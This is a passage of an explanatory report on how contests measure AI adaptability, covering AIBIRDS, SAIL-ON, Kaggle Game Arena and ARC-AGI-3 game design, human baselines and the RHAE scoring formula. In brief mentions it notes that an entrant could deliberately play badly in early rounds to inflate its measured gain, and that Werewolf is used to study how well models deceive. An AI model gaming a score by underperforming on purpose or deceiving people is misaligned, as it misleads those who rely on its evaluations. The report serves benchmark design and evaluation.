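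AIBIRDS, an annual contest for programs that play Angry Birds, used this design in 2021. In the game, a player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltering in structures. Xue, Pinto and colleagues describe the contest's novelty track in *Science Birds Novelty*. Each trial had zero to ten normal games followed by 40 changed ones, and the competitors knew neither number. Agents could learn during a trial, but the organisers reset them before the next. The six novelties included a new object that deducted 10,000 points when hit, a stronger slingshot launch for red birds and a game turned upside down. Each novelty had ten trials, and another ten trials had no novelty.

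After each game, the agent reported how likely it thought it was that a change had occurred. The main prize went to the agent with the most points in the changed games, and a separate award went to the best detector:

| Agent | Trials with correct detection | Changed games needed to detect | Points in changed games (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 |
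| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND won the detection award because it was fairly reliable and fast, but it came fifth of six on points. BamBirds beat it by almost eight million points while detecting hardly anything. The points don't show which agent recovered best, however, because they are totals. Xue and colleagues do not compare them with each agent's results in normal games, so CIMARRON may simply have been better at Angry Birds.

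SAIL-ON's tests with the board game Monopoly showed a similar gap between detection and performance. Each trial had 100 games, and the novelty stayed in place once it appeared. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that its agent detected hard "CN" novelties, one of the three types tested, in 48% of cases, against 24% for its best competitor. Yet it won only 28.9% of its games under those novelties, while the best competitor won 43.2%. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the programme as a whole that recovery does not directly depend on accurate detection. Agents that could also describe the novelty gained little from doing so.

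Secrecy had a cost too. Because the evaluators hid the novelties and the methods for generating them, outside reviewers had trouble verifying the results.

### Notice, timing and size

Besides choosing what to change, the organiser decides whether to announce the change, how sudden and how large it is, and how long it lasts. Each choice needs a different comparison.

When a contest announces a change, entrants have to adjust to it but don't have to detect it. Keplinger and colleagues allow three levels of notice: entrants can be told that something has changed, told by how much, or given a full model of the current conditions. Running the same change with and without notice shows how much the notice helps, and it does not help every entrant. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers kept changing the pole's mass. Monte Carlo tree search earned an average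 reward of 703 with notice and 149 without, but AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained neural network, did slightly worse with notice, at 204 against 251.

A contest with silent shifts also needs trials in which nothing changes, like the ten in AIBIRDS. These trials reveal false alarms and show how scores would have moved without a shift. Practice can raise scores, and clutter can lower them, as it did for the coding agents in EvoCode-Bench. The organiser should compare a changed round with the same round of an unchanged run, not just with the round before.

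Gradual changes are harder to evaluate than sudden ones because an entrant may keep up without detecting a change, or fall behind even though no single step stands out. To compare the two, an organiser should end both at the same parameter value and score entrants there. An average over the whole run would favour the gradual version if the final conditions were the hardest, since its entrants would spend less time in them.

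An entrant may do best to ignore a temporary change. In the door game from the previous section, suppose that the prize moves to a new door and later returns. An entrant that remembers only the latest door opens it first and needs five openings on average to find the prize again, while one that remembers both doors needs at most two. To measure what an entrant forgot while adapting, the organiser needs another copy of it that stayed under the old conditions throughout. If the two copies score the same after the change ends, the temporary change caused no lasting loss in performance.

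Luck in individual games can hide the effects of small changes. More runs help, as does using the same random events in the changed and unchanged versions. Large changes can make a task impossible, in which case every entrant fails and the contest doesn't measure adaptability. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested people on the modified Angry Birds tasks in *NovPhy* to check that humans could adapt to the changes. The people did much better than the AI agents and usually adapted faster.

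The organiser must also make sure that entrants cannot avoid the change. Gamage and colleagues give the example of a bowling lane that becomes slippery, which affects every player because every ball has to roll over it. They paired each changed task with a normal one that needed a different solution. This makes adaptation easier to measure but makes detecting the change trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. They therefore recommend separate trials for detection, in which the old solution still works.

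### Checking whether the new task is simply harder

Suppose an entrant scores 80 after several rounds of practice, then 50 in the first round after the conditions change. A fresh copy of the same system, which never saw the old conditions, also scores 50 under the new ones. Despite the 30-point drop, the practised entrant's old habits did no net harm.

That result still leaves two explanations, and the organiser needs the fresh entrant's score under the old conditions to choose between them:

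| Entrant | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised under the old conditions | 80 | 50 |
| Fresh, if the new task is harder | 80 | 50 |
| Fresh, if the two tasks are equally hard | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a practiced entrant's score falls from 80 to 50 when the conditions change, and a fresh entrant also scores 50 under the new conditions. If the fresh entrant scores 80 under the old conditions, practice had added nothing and the new task is 30 points harder. If it scores 50, the two tasks are equally hard for a beginner, and practice had added 30 points, none of which carried over.

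If the fresh entrant had instead scored 65 under the new conditions, the practised entrant's old habits would have lowered its score by 15 points. If the fresh entrant had scored 35, the practised entrant's experience would have raised its score by 15 points, even though that score had still fallen after the change. Letting both continue for a few rounds also shows whether experience speeds up recovery. A practised entrant that returns to 70 in one round has an advantage over a newcomer that needs three rounds to get there, even if both began at 50.

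SAIL-ON's two recovery ratios differ in how they treat a change that makes the task harder. If a change halves every agent's score, from 80 to 40, reaction performance falls to 0.5, which looks like a failure to recover. Task improvement is also 0.5, but on that ratio 0.5 correctly means that the agent and the baseline scored the same. The baseline can't stand in for a fresh entrant, however, because it has also practised under the old conditions.

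Organisers also can't reliably judge in advance how difficult a change will be. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) says that SAIL-ON's teams graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, both to detect and to cope with. In the Monopoly tests, the agent won 76.5% of its games without novelty and 94.4% with one type of "medium" novelty, so that change apparently made the game easier for it. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand, partly because difficulty depends on the agent.

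Keplinger and colleagues' toolkit can measure how disruptive a change is by running several policies that worked well before it and calculating how much their rewards fall on average. The fall may come from a harder task or from policies that no longer fit. This measure is a substitute for their ideal comparison, between an entrant and the best possible policy for the new conditions, because that policy is usually unknown.

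An entrant that never acts gives a cruder check on whether new conditions are harsher in themselves. In MOASEI's wildfire track, the University of Tehran's average reward fell from 6.53 in the second configuration to −0.39 in the third, where agents and fires came and went much more often. An idle team's average also fell, from −4.20 to −6.00. That team had no strategy that could stop working, so the third configuration must have been harsher, but its result doesn't show how much of Tehran's larger fall this explains.

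Creating a fresh entrant from a submitted program may require retraining the program without the old conditions. An organiser can clear a commercial model's context and notes but cannot remove what it learned in training. If the old conditions are the ordinary rules of chess, for example, even a copy with empty notes was trained on them.

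## How organisers choose and test the tasks

Organisers can choose tasks that a commercial model's training probably didn't cover, since they cannot erase what the model learned. They can use an existing game, use software to generate variants of one, or build new games for the contest. The choice affects the cost, how much entrants already know about the game, and how closely organisers can control the difficulty.

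### Existing games

Kaggle Game Arena uses games that people already play. It opened with chess in August 2025 and added Werewolf and heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, in February 2026. Google gave two main reasons for using games: they end with a clear result, and they get harder as the opponents improve. Because the models play each other, the organiser doesn't have to write harder questions for better models.

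Each game in Google's Game Arena tests different skills. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that chess tests strategic reasoning and planning. But chess players can see the whole board, while people making real decisions usually lack some information. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out from conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Google uses the game to test communication, negotiation and the ability to spot manipulation. The models also play the werewolves, so Google can study how well they deceive. Poker adds luck and risk, and a model has to estimate its opponent's cards and adapt to their style. Google also plans to add Go and video games.

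The Pokémon Company gave similar reasons for choosing its trading card game for a 2026 Kaggle contest, which is separate from Game Arena. JPGames' *The Pokémon Company will KI-Agenten entwickeln lassen* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the large number of cards, the hidden information and the need to react to unexpected turns. Agents may use only cards from a pool the organisers provide, so the organisers can adjust the difficulty somewhat without changing the game's rules.

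Organisers can use existing games with little preparation because the rules, and often the software and strong opponents, are already there. The drawback is that models have already encountered these games in some form. The internet is full of chess games and chess advice, and Kelly notes that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 models used familiar chess ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. That knowledge helps a model win, but the model acquired it before the contest. Poker and Werewolf are well known too, although the cards and conversations differ each time. Game Arena is therefore better suited to testing whether a model can adapt to a particular opponent than whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

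### Generated variants

An organiser can also write a program that generates variants, as the Lux organisers did with their maps and hidden parameters. Writing the program takes work, but it can then produce far more variants than an entrant could memorise, with almost no extra work for each one.

Entrants can still prepare for the generator as a whole. If an entrant trains on enough variants, any new one will resemble something it has already seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this probably happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, even though people designed those puzzles by hand. A published generator makes this preparation easier, because entrants can produce as many genuine variants as they like.

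A generator that only rearranges known mechanics can't test how entrants handle mechanics they have never met. That isn't always a problem, and in Lux it was part of the design.

Generators also let organisers finely adjust conditions by changing one number at a time. SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests showed that this does not guarantee control over difficulty, so organisers still have to try out the variants before relying on them.

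### Games built for the contest

Building new games gives the organiser the most control over what entrants already know, but it also costs the most. ARC Prize built new games for ARC-AGI-3, and its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as handcrafted by human designers. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it had to hire eleven game developers. They started with Unity, a widely used game engine, but found it too slow to work with and built their own. Kamradt had also underestimated the work of hiring, managing and sometimes firing developers.

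The designers could use only core knowledge, meaning basic ideas that people have without special education. For example, players may need to understand that hidden objects still exist, that one shape can enclose another, that things fall and bounce, or that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and they don't rely on cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has a four-character code, such as ls20. ARC Prize keeps their informal names secret because a name might give away the goal.

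Other rules cover how the games get harder between the easy first level and the sixth or later one. Designers had to add difficulty by combining several mechanics, rather than by scaling up a single mechanic or hiding important information. In ls20, for instance, the player moves around a map to bring a symbol to a matching object, but has to transform the symbol on the way. The games are turn-based so that quick reflexes don't help.

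The designers also tried to avoid similarities with existing games. This limits how much a model can gain from remembering other games, but those memories can still mislead it and lower its score. Kamradt told Push to Talk that early models sometimes mistook a game for Battleships or Pac-Man and kept acting on that mistake.

ARC Prize checked that the games differed from each other using the practical test mentioned earlier, which compares the lengths of the programs needed to solve them. Suppose two games each take a 100-line program to solve. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, it is at least 50% shorter than the two programs combined, and the games are probably too similar. If the single program needs 110 lines, the pair passes, even though most of the code must serve both games.

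The test is weaker still when one game is more complicated than the other. If the shortest solutions take 150 and 50 lines, the joint program would again have to fit into 100 lines, but the first game alone needs 150. The test can therefore detect near copies, but it can't rule out looser similarities that might help an entrant, such as two games that share a way of moving objects.

### From specification to release

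Each game went through four stages:

1. **Specification.** The developer wrote about half a page describing the idea, and the team criticised it before anyone wrote code.
2. **Internal test.** The developer built a prototype, and members of the team played it.
3. **External test.** People who had never seen the game tried to finish it. If too few succeeded, the game went back to the developer.
4. **Release.** The game was finished, and ARC Prize could assign it to one of its public or private sets.

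ARC Prize had planned for developers to finish one game before starting the next, but the stages took different amounts of time, and developers got more done by working on three or four games at once.

The foundation ran external tests in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2, it had held large sessions two or three months apart, but that schedule would have delayed feedback too long for games that needed repeated revision. When people failed to finish a game, the team looked for the level where most of them had stopped and watched recordings to see why. The cause was often an unclear mechanic or a sudden jump in difficulty.

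The testers tried 414 candidate games, and the final collection has 135, about one for every three candidates. *ARC-AGI-3* reports participation fees of $115 to $140 per session. If each of the 486 participants attended once, the fees would total about $56,000 to $68,000, before bonuses and the developers' pay.

### Checking for lucky wins

A game that an entrant can win by pressing buttons at random doesn't test whether the entrant can learn. ARC Prize ran into this problem in the summer of 2025, when it released three preview games and held a small contest on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven of the entries. Four relied on guided random exploration, and each completed between 11 and 18 levels. The other three used language models, and none completed more than five. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen,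 and took about 256,000 actions. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

The organisers added automated checks for the full collection. Software first played each game at random for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that were trivial to win. It then played for up to 1,000,000 steps to check that random play never beat any level after the first. In another run of the same length, it tested all levels for crashes and other rare faults. The software also replayed recorded wins and losses to check that the same actions always produced the same result.

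Even a long run of random play can fail to reveal that a level is a little too easy. If one attempt at a level takes 100 steps, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts, on average, would still have about a 37% chance of going unbeaten for the whole run.

ARC Prize therefore also estimated the odds more directly, by mapping the positions that a player can reach. Starting from a level's opening position, the software tries the valid actions and records where each one leads. When different sequences of actions lead to the same position, it treats them as one. The result is a graph, with positions as points and actions as arrows between them. The chance of a random win from any position is then the average over the *n* actions available there:

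P(position) = [P(after action 1) + … + P(after action *n*)] ÷ *n*

ARC Prize's ceiling for random play was one win in 10,000 attempts at a level. Suppose that a level offers four actions each turn, only one is right, and any mistake ends the attempt. If winning takes six turns, random play wins once in 4,096 attempts on average, which is too often. Adding a seventh turn lowers the rate to once in 16,384, so the level would pass.

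When a graph is too large to map completely, the software calculates bounds on the probability instead. One way is to count every unexplored position as a loss for the lower bound and as a win for the upper bound. The level passes if the upper bound is below the ceiling.

Random play wins the first level of ls20, a tutorial level, 1 time in 355, about 28 times as often as the ceiling allows. The level's graph is small enough to calculate this rate exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels because they are meant to show the player how the game works. The scoring formula also gives the first level the least weight.

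These checks cover only purely random play. An agent that remembers which actions did nothing, as StochasticGoose did, can win much more often than once in 10,000 attempts without understanding the game.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize launched the benchmark with the claim that humans score 100%. It admits a game if at least two of about ten testers, playing independently, complete every level the first time they see it. The 100% therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

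The participants were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for any special skill. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and nobody explained the games. Participants had one attempt at each game but could restart a level at any time. Each attempt had a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize supervised the sessions because it couldn't be sure that people who had played the preview online were seeing the games for the first time.

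ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for all 25 public games. It counts 458 participants in the study as a whole, slightly fewer than the paper's 486. On the public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. These six games show the range:

| Game | Levels | People who tried it | People who finished it | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
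| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of the players. The average completion rate was 45%, so a person who matched the average player on every game would finish about 11.

Many of those who failed still got a long way. In bp35, only two of 14 people finished all nine levels, but another eight completed at least six. In sp80, five of the ten best attempts ended with no more than two levels completed. A failure doesn't always show that the game was too hard for the player. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit, so many people seem to have given up or moved on to another game. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort, but the remaining sessions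 may still include people who gave up after a serious try.

A game can qualify under the two-person rule even if few people can finish it. If each tester had a 10% chance of finishing, at least two of ten would do so about 26% of the time. At a 20% chance, the game would qualify 62% of the time, and at 50% it would almost always qualify. A game is also more likely to qualify when more people test it, and the public games had between 10 and 54 testers each. Two successes can show that an untrained person is able to finish a game, but ten testers are too few to measure how hard it is.

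An organiser can instead compare AI with the typical player. *VISTA*, a 2026 paper about a harness for visual games, does this for AI GameStore, another collection of games for testing AI. For each game, the paper sets 100 as the median score of everyone who played it, including those who did badly. The players came from a group of 106 people recruited online.

### Why the private games are different

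ARC Prize divided the 135 games into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. The public games are a demonstration. ARC Prize wanted them to be clear and fun, and made them easier for both people and AI.

The private games are harder than the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games, and may require a player to combine them in more complicated ways. If the two sets were similar, a developer could train a model on thousands of imitations of the public games and expect the training to help with the private ones. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably won't help much because the private ones are too different. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

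This makes a public score a poor guide to a private one, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed, even if nobody has tuned a harness to the public games. ARC Prize leaves public scores off its official leaderboard and says they are not a valid measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

Outside researchers have little choice but to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, notes that ARC Prize does not release the private sets for general academic use. Its experiments therefore used the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total.

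The secrecy also limits what outsiders can check about the human results. ARC Prize published step-by-step records of all 342 attempts at the public games, but doing the same for the private games, which are used for the official AI scores, would reveal their contents. The private games are harder for people too, so people's completion rate on them is probably below 42%.

### How selection changes the gap

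Choosing tasks by who can solve them changes the gap between human and AI scores. Suppose an organiser has 100 tasks. Human testers solve 70 of them and an AI model solves 40, with the same success rate on the tasks the humans solved as on those they didn't. The table shows how the gap changes when the organiser keeps only some of the tasks.

| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | Human score | AI score | Gap in points |
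|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Tasks that humans solved | 70 | 100% | 40% | 60 |
| Tasks that humans solved and the AI did not | 42 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Neither the humans nor the model has changed, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 100.

ARC-AGI-3's rule for admitting games resembles the second row. *ARC-AGI-3* describes no rule for rejecting games that a leading model had solved. The selection against AI came earlier, in the design. The stated aim of the ARC-AGI series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, so ARC Prize looked for a format that people could handle and models could not. It also banned language and specialist knowledge, which excluded areas where models are strong. Because ARC Prize revised or dropped games that too few people could finish, the collection can't show whether AI learns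 some unfamiliar games more easily than people do.

A forum user, momom2, called the comparison between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism is partly fair, because the admission rule guarantees the human figure. But the gap on the chosen games was real. Six of ten people finished all seven levels of vc33, one of the public games, while Push to Talk reported around the launch that no general commercial model had beaten even one. ARC Prize published its admission rule, so readers can see where the 100% comes from.

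A gap chosen this way can close quickly, because it depends on the weaknesses of the models available when the organiser designed the tasks. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when its harness preserved its private reasoning. This showed that Astra had overcome the difficulties ARC Prize had built the games around, but not that it could handle every kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, unlike much of the real world.

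To estimate how well an entrant copes with unfamiliar situations in general, an organiser would have to draw tasks at random from a defined population of such situations. A task generator provides only a narrow population. For example, an agent's average result over many random games of Lux AI Season 3 is a good estimate of how it would do across all the games that the Lux software can produce. Nobody has defined a comparable population of the unfamiliar situations that an AI system might meet outside a contest.

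## How play is turned into an adaptability score

When play ends, the organiser has a list of results or a log of moves and must reduce it to a number for each entrant. Most adaptability scores belong to one of six families. (Head-to-head contests often convert wins into ratings, which the section on changing opponents covers.)

| Family | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | s(n) | Performance after all the practice |
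| Total | s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n) | Performance over the whole contest |
| Raw gain | s(n) − s(1) | Points added since the first round |
| Share of room gained | [s(n) − s(1)] ÷ [M − s(1)] | Points added, out of those still available |
| Recovery time | smallest k for which s(c + k) ≥ p × s(c) | Rounds needed to regain a share p of the old level |
| Efficiency at first contact | h ÷ a | Moves needed on a new task, against a reference |

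Here s(1) is the score in the first round, s(n) is the score in the last round, M is the maximum score for a round, and c is the last round before a change. In the last row, a is the entrant's number of moves and h is the reference number of moves, usually a human's.

### When the families disagree

Suppose A and B play two rounds of a new game, with up to 50 points available in each. A's score rises from 40 in the first round to 46 in the second, and B's rises from 10 to 26.

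| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | 46 | 26 | A |
| Total | 86 | 36 | A |
| Raw gain | 6 | 16 | B |
| Share of room gained | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 | A |

B gained more points than A, but A started only ten points below the maximum, so it could not have gained as many. Raw gain therefore favours entrants that start with low scores. Dividing each entrant's gain by the most it could have gained corrects for this, but it treats the last few points as no harder to win than the first few, when they are usually harder.

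The share of room also depends on the maximum score. If a round were worth up to 100 points, the same scores would give A 6 ÷ 60, or 0.10, and B 16 ÷ 90, or 0.18. B leads whenever the maximum is above 58. The measure therefore suits a game with a fixed maximum, such as the 21 objectives in EBR-bench, but not a contest scored in money. It also becomes erratic when an entrant starts near the maximum. If the maximum is 50, an entrant that goes from 49 to 50 gets a perfect 1.0, one that slips from 49 to 47 gets −2, and one that starts at 50 has no defined result.

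Both measures of gain depend heavily on the first round. If B scored 10 in that round through bad luck and would normally have scored 16, six of its 16 points of gain are only a return to normal. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't stop an entrant from deliberately playing badly at first. Publishing the first and last scores beside the gain at least lets readers see where the entrant started.

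Measuring recovery time requires a threshold for what counts as recovery. In the toy contest at the start of this report, the rule change took B from 70 to 50 and back to 70, and A from 80 to 40 and then 45. If recovery means reaching 90% of the old level, B took two rounds and A had not recovered when the contest ended. The organiser should record A's time as "more than two", because leaving A out would make the average recovery look faster than it was. With a threshold of 70%, B recovers in the first round, because 50 is 71% of 70. Setting the same target score for all entrants would stop weak ones from recovering too easily, but the measure would then partly reflect skill again.

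Measuring efficiency at first contact takes only one attempt at an unfamiliar task, so it doesn't require comparing early and late rounds. ARC-AGI-3 uses the most elaborate version of this measure.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". The idea came from Success weighted by Path Length, a measure for robot navigation that combines reaching the target with taking a short route. The calculation has five steps:

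1. **Count the moves.** Every command that the entrant sends to the game counts as an action. Restarting a level counts too, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out.
2. **Compare with people.** The baseline h comes from first-time players who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them by number of moves and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five.
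3. **Score each level.** A completed level scores (h ÷ a)², up to a limit of 1.15. An unfinished level scores 0.
4. **Combine the levels.** The game score is a weighted average in which level one has weight 1, level two has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
5. **Combine the games.** The final score is the plain average over all games.

For a game with n levels, of which the entrant completes the first k, with S(l) as the score on level l, the fourth step is:

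Game score = the smaller of
- [1 × S(1) + 2 × S(2) + … + n × S(n)] ÷ [1 + 2 + … + n]
- [1 + 2 + … + k] ÷ [1 + 2 + … + n]

ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths differ. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five moves for level one and about 50 for level six, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Five wasted moves would more than double the count on level one but add only about 10% on level six, so a total for the whole game would hide poor play on the short level. The level weights limit the gain from lucky wins on early levels.

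The following game has five levels, and the AI never finishes the last one:

| Level (= weight) | Human moves | AI moves | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (weights: 15) | | | | | 4.00 |

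The game score is 4 ÷ 15, or 26.7%. The limit for completing four of the five levels is 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't lower the score here. Without squaring, the weighted scores would add up to 6, for a game score of 40%.

The AI completed 80% of the levels, using at most twice as many moves as the human baseline on each, but scored just over a quarter of the points. It lost 33.3 points for not finishing level five and 40 for finishing other levels slowly. Finishing level five in 80 moves would have raised the score to 35%, while finishing it in 200 would have added only 1.3 points.

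### What squaring changes

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to entrant moves because an entrant that needs twice as many moves as a person would otherwise get half marks, which ARC Prize considers too generous. This supports a steeper penalty but doesn't explain why the exponent should be exactly two.

The exponent can decide who wins. Suppose one entrant finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as the human baseline, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The first entrant would win by 50% to 40% without squaring, but lose by 25% to 40% with it.

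momom2, the forum user who criticised the choice of games, also objects to this formula. Squaring and heavier weights for late levels make the score most informative near human performance, and much less so below it. The launch results illustrate the problem. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, completing one first level at the human pace would add 1 ÷ 21 ÷ 55, or about 0.09 points, to the final score. Claude Opus 4.6's leading score of 0.5% was therefore worth about six such levels, or 23 if it took twice as many moves as people did. A lead of a few tenths of a point at that end of the scale may come from a handful of tutorial levels.

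The limit of five times the human number of moves can matter more than ARC Prize suggests. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the limit's effect negligible because a level completed that slowly earns at most 4%. But an entrant that runs out of moves also loses every later level. Suppose an entrant needs six times the human count on level two of a five-level game and matches people on the other levels. It would score 87% without the limit but only 6.7% with it, because it would have to stop on level two. This pattern may be rare, but an entrant that struggles early and then masters the game has clearly adapted.

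### The cap on each level

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed two parts of the formula, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize had found a level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, which was unfair when the baseline was so tight. It had also seen players beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. ARC Prize puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point.

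The paper, dated six days later, is inconsistent about the new cap. Its text gives each level a score between 0% and 115%. Its equation, however, limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it:

Paper's equation: S = [the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a]²

Since 1.15² is 1.3225, this would allow about 132%. ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio first and says that a level "can receive at most 1.15". *Schema* writes the formula the same way:

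Documentation and *Schema*: S = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

*VISTA*, which used the official scoring software, also gives this form, so the equation in *ARC-AGI-3* probably has a notation error that puts the square in the wrong place.

Anyone who recalculated scores from the paper's equation could still get quite different results. Suppose that an entrant beats the human baseline by a wide margin on four levels and needs twice the human number of moves on the fifth:

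| Cap on each level | Highest level score | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the old rule | 1.00 | 75.0% |
| 115%, applied after squaring | 1.15 | 85.0% |
| 1.15, applied before squaring | 1.3225 | 96.5% |

*Witness* (2026), a paper that uses RHAE for a different set of puzzles, explains that points above 100% can make up for a slow level but never for an unsolved one. The limit on the game score prevents that.

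An entrant that understands a level can easily reach the cap. If people need 100 moves, the entrant can reach it by finishing in 93. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which its agent, SARBLOH, cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. SARBLOH matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the cleared levels and reached the cap on 62%, so it reached the cap on almost every level it completed at human pace or better. Its overall score was only 59.4% because it missed some levels and completed others slowly.

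Two entrants that reach the RHAE cap get the same score for the level, even if one needs 93 moves and the other needs 40. In its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, but its score of 98.6% doesn't show that margin. *VISTA* therefore also reports total moves, and *Witness* adds uncapped scores.

momom2 calls RHAE close to a yes-or-no test of whether an entrant matches the best human. That overstates the case, since the baseline is now a median and official scores have ranged widely between 0% and 100%. But ARC Prize has seen something similar in the play itself. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even on games it could solve. Instead, ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern" in which leading models generally play at about human efficiency once they understand a game. If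 that holds, counting moves adds less to a simple count of completed levels than its designers expected, at least for leading models.

### What the baseline stands for

The human baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so a score of 100% represents the typical successful player. momom2 estimates from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the public games falls within that range.

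Late levels count the most toward the game score, but the fewest people complete them. In sp80, for example, only two of 12 people completed level six. The upper median of two players is the slower one, so the standard for that level comes from a single person's play. The level accounts for 6 ÷ 21, or 29%, of the game score.

The move count also combines learning a game with carrying out a plan. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates how many moves each level would take someone who already understood the game, and attributes the extra moves in the best first attempts to learning. Suppose a level takes 20 moves with full knowledge, a person needs 30, and an AI needs 25. The AI used 17% fewer moves in total but half as many for learning, five instead of ten. RHAE uses only the totals, so it doesn't measure the difference in learning separately.

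Other researchers have used the formula with different baselines. *Witness* uses the average count for successful team members who had not seen the rules. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar score to a maze test and sets the reference at 70% of the permitted steps, which it says is not a calibrated human baseline. A score of 80% on one of these tests is therefore not equivalent to 80% on ARC-AGI-3.

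### Thinking, money and risk

RHAE counts moves in the game but not reasoning, tool use or simulated moves. In one level of ls20, *Schema*'s agent expanded 2,496 nodes in a search through its own model of the game before it found a 15-move plan. Only the 15 moves count towards the score. People's planning isn't counted either, but they can't plan on that scale.

ARC Prize defends counting moves by distinguishing cost, which measures computing resources, from action efficiency, which measures how much experience an entrant needs. Moves are the right measure when each trial is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, but a company paying for the model would also want to know its cost.

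More reasoning can lower the total cost of a test if it saves enough moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra's full test cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and $49,791 with no extra reasoning, and the cheaper run scored much higher. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's 99.9% run cost even less, at $18,817.

Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, about one twenty-fifth as much. It also gives a human cost based only on the electricity value of the brain's energy, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. The testers' fee is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for a model or a person, because the price of a commercial model covers much more than electricity.

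A small lead in score can mean little unless the cost is also known. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports 38.06% for its agent, DreamTeam, and 36.08% for an agent from the company Symbolica AI. The Symbolica run cost about $1,005, while DreamTeam's default settings allow up to $2,000 of spending on a single game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows cost beside score. For example, it lists an agent called Tycho as scoring 100% on the public games for $2,986.

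Dollar figures also depend on the supplier's prices and go out of date. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* measures usage in "cost tokens", a million of which cost $15 with GPT-5.4 but $30 with GPT-5.5. Organisers should publish token counts, the prices they used and the time taken, as well as the total cost.

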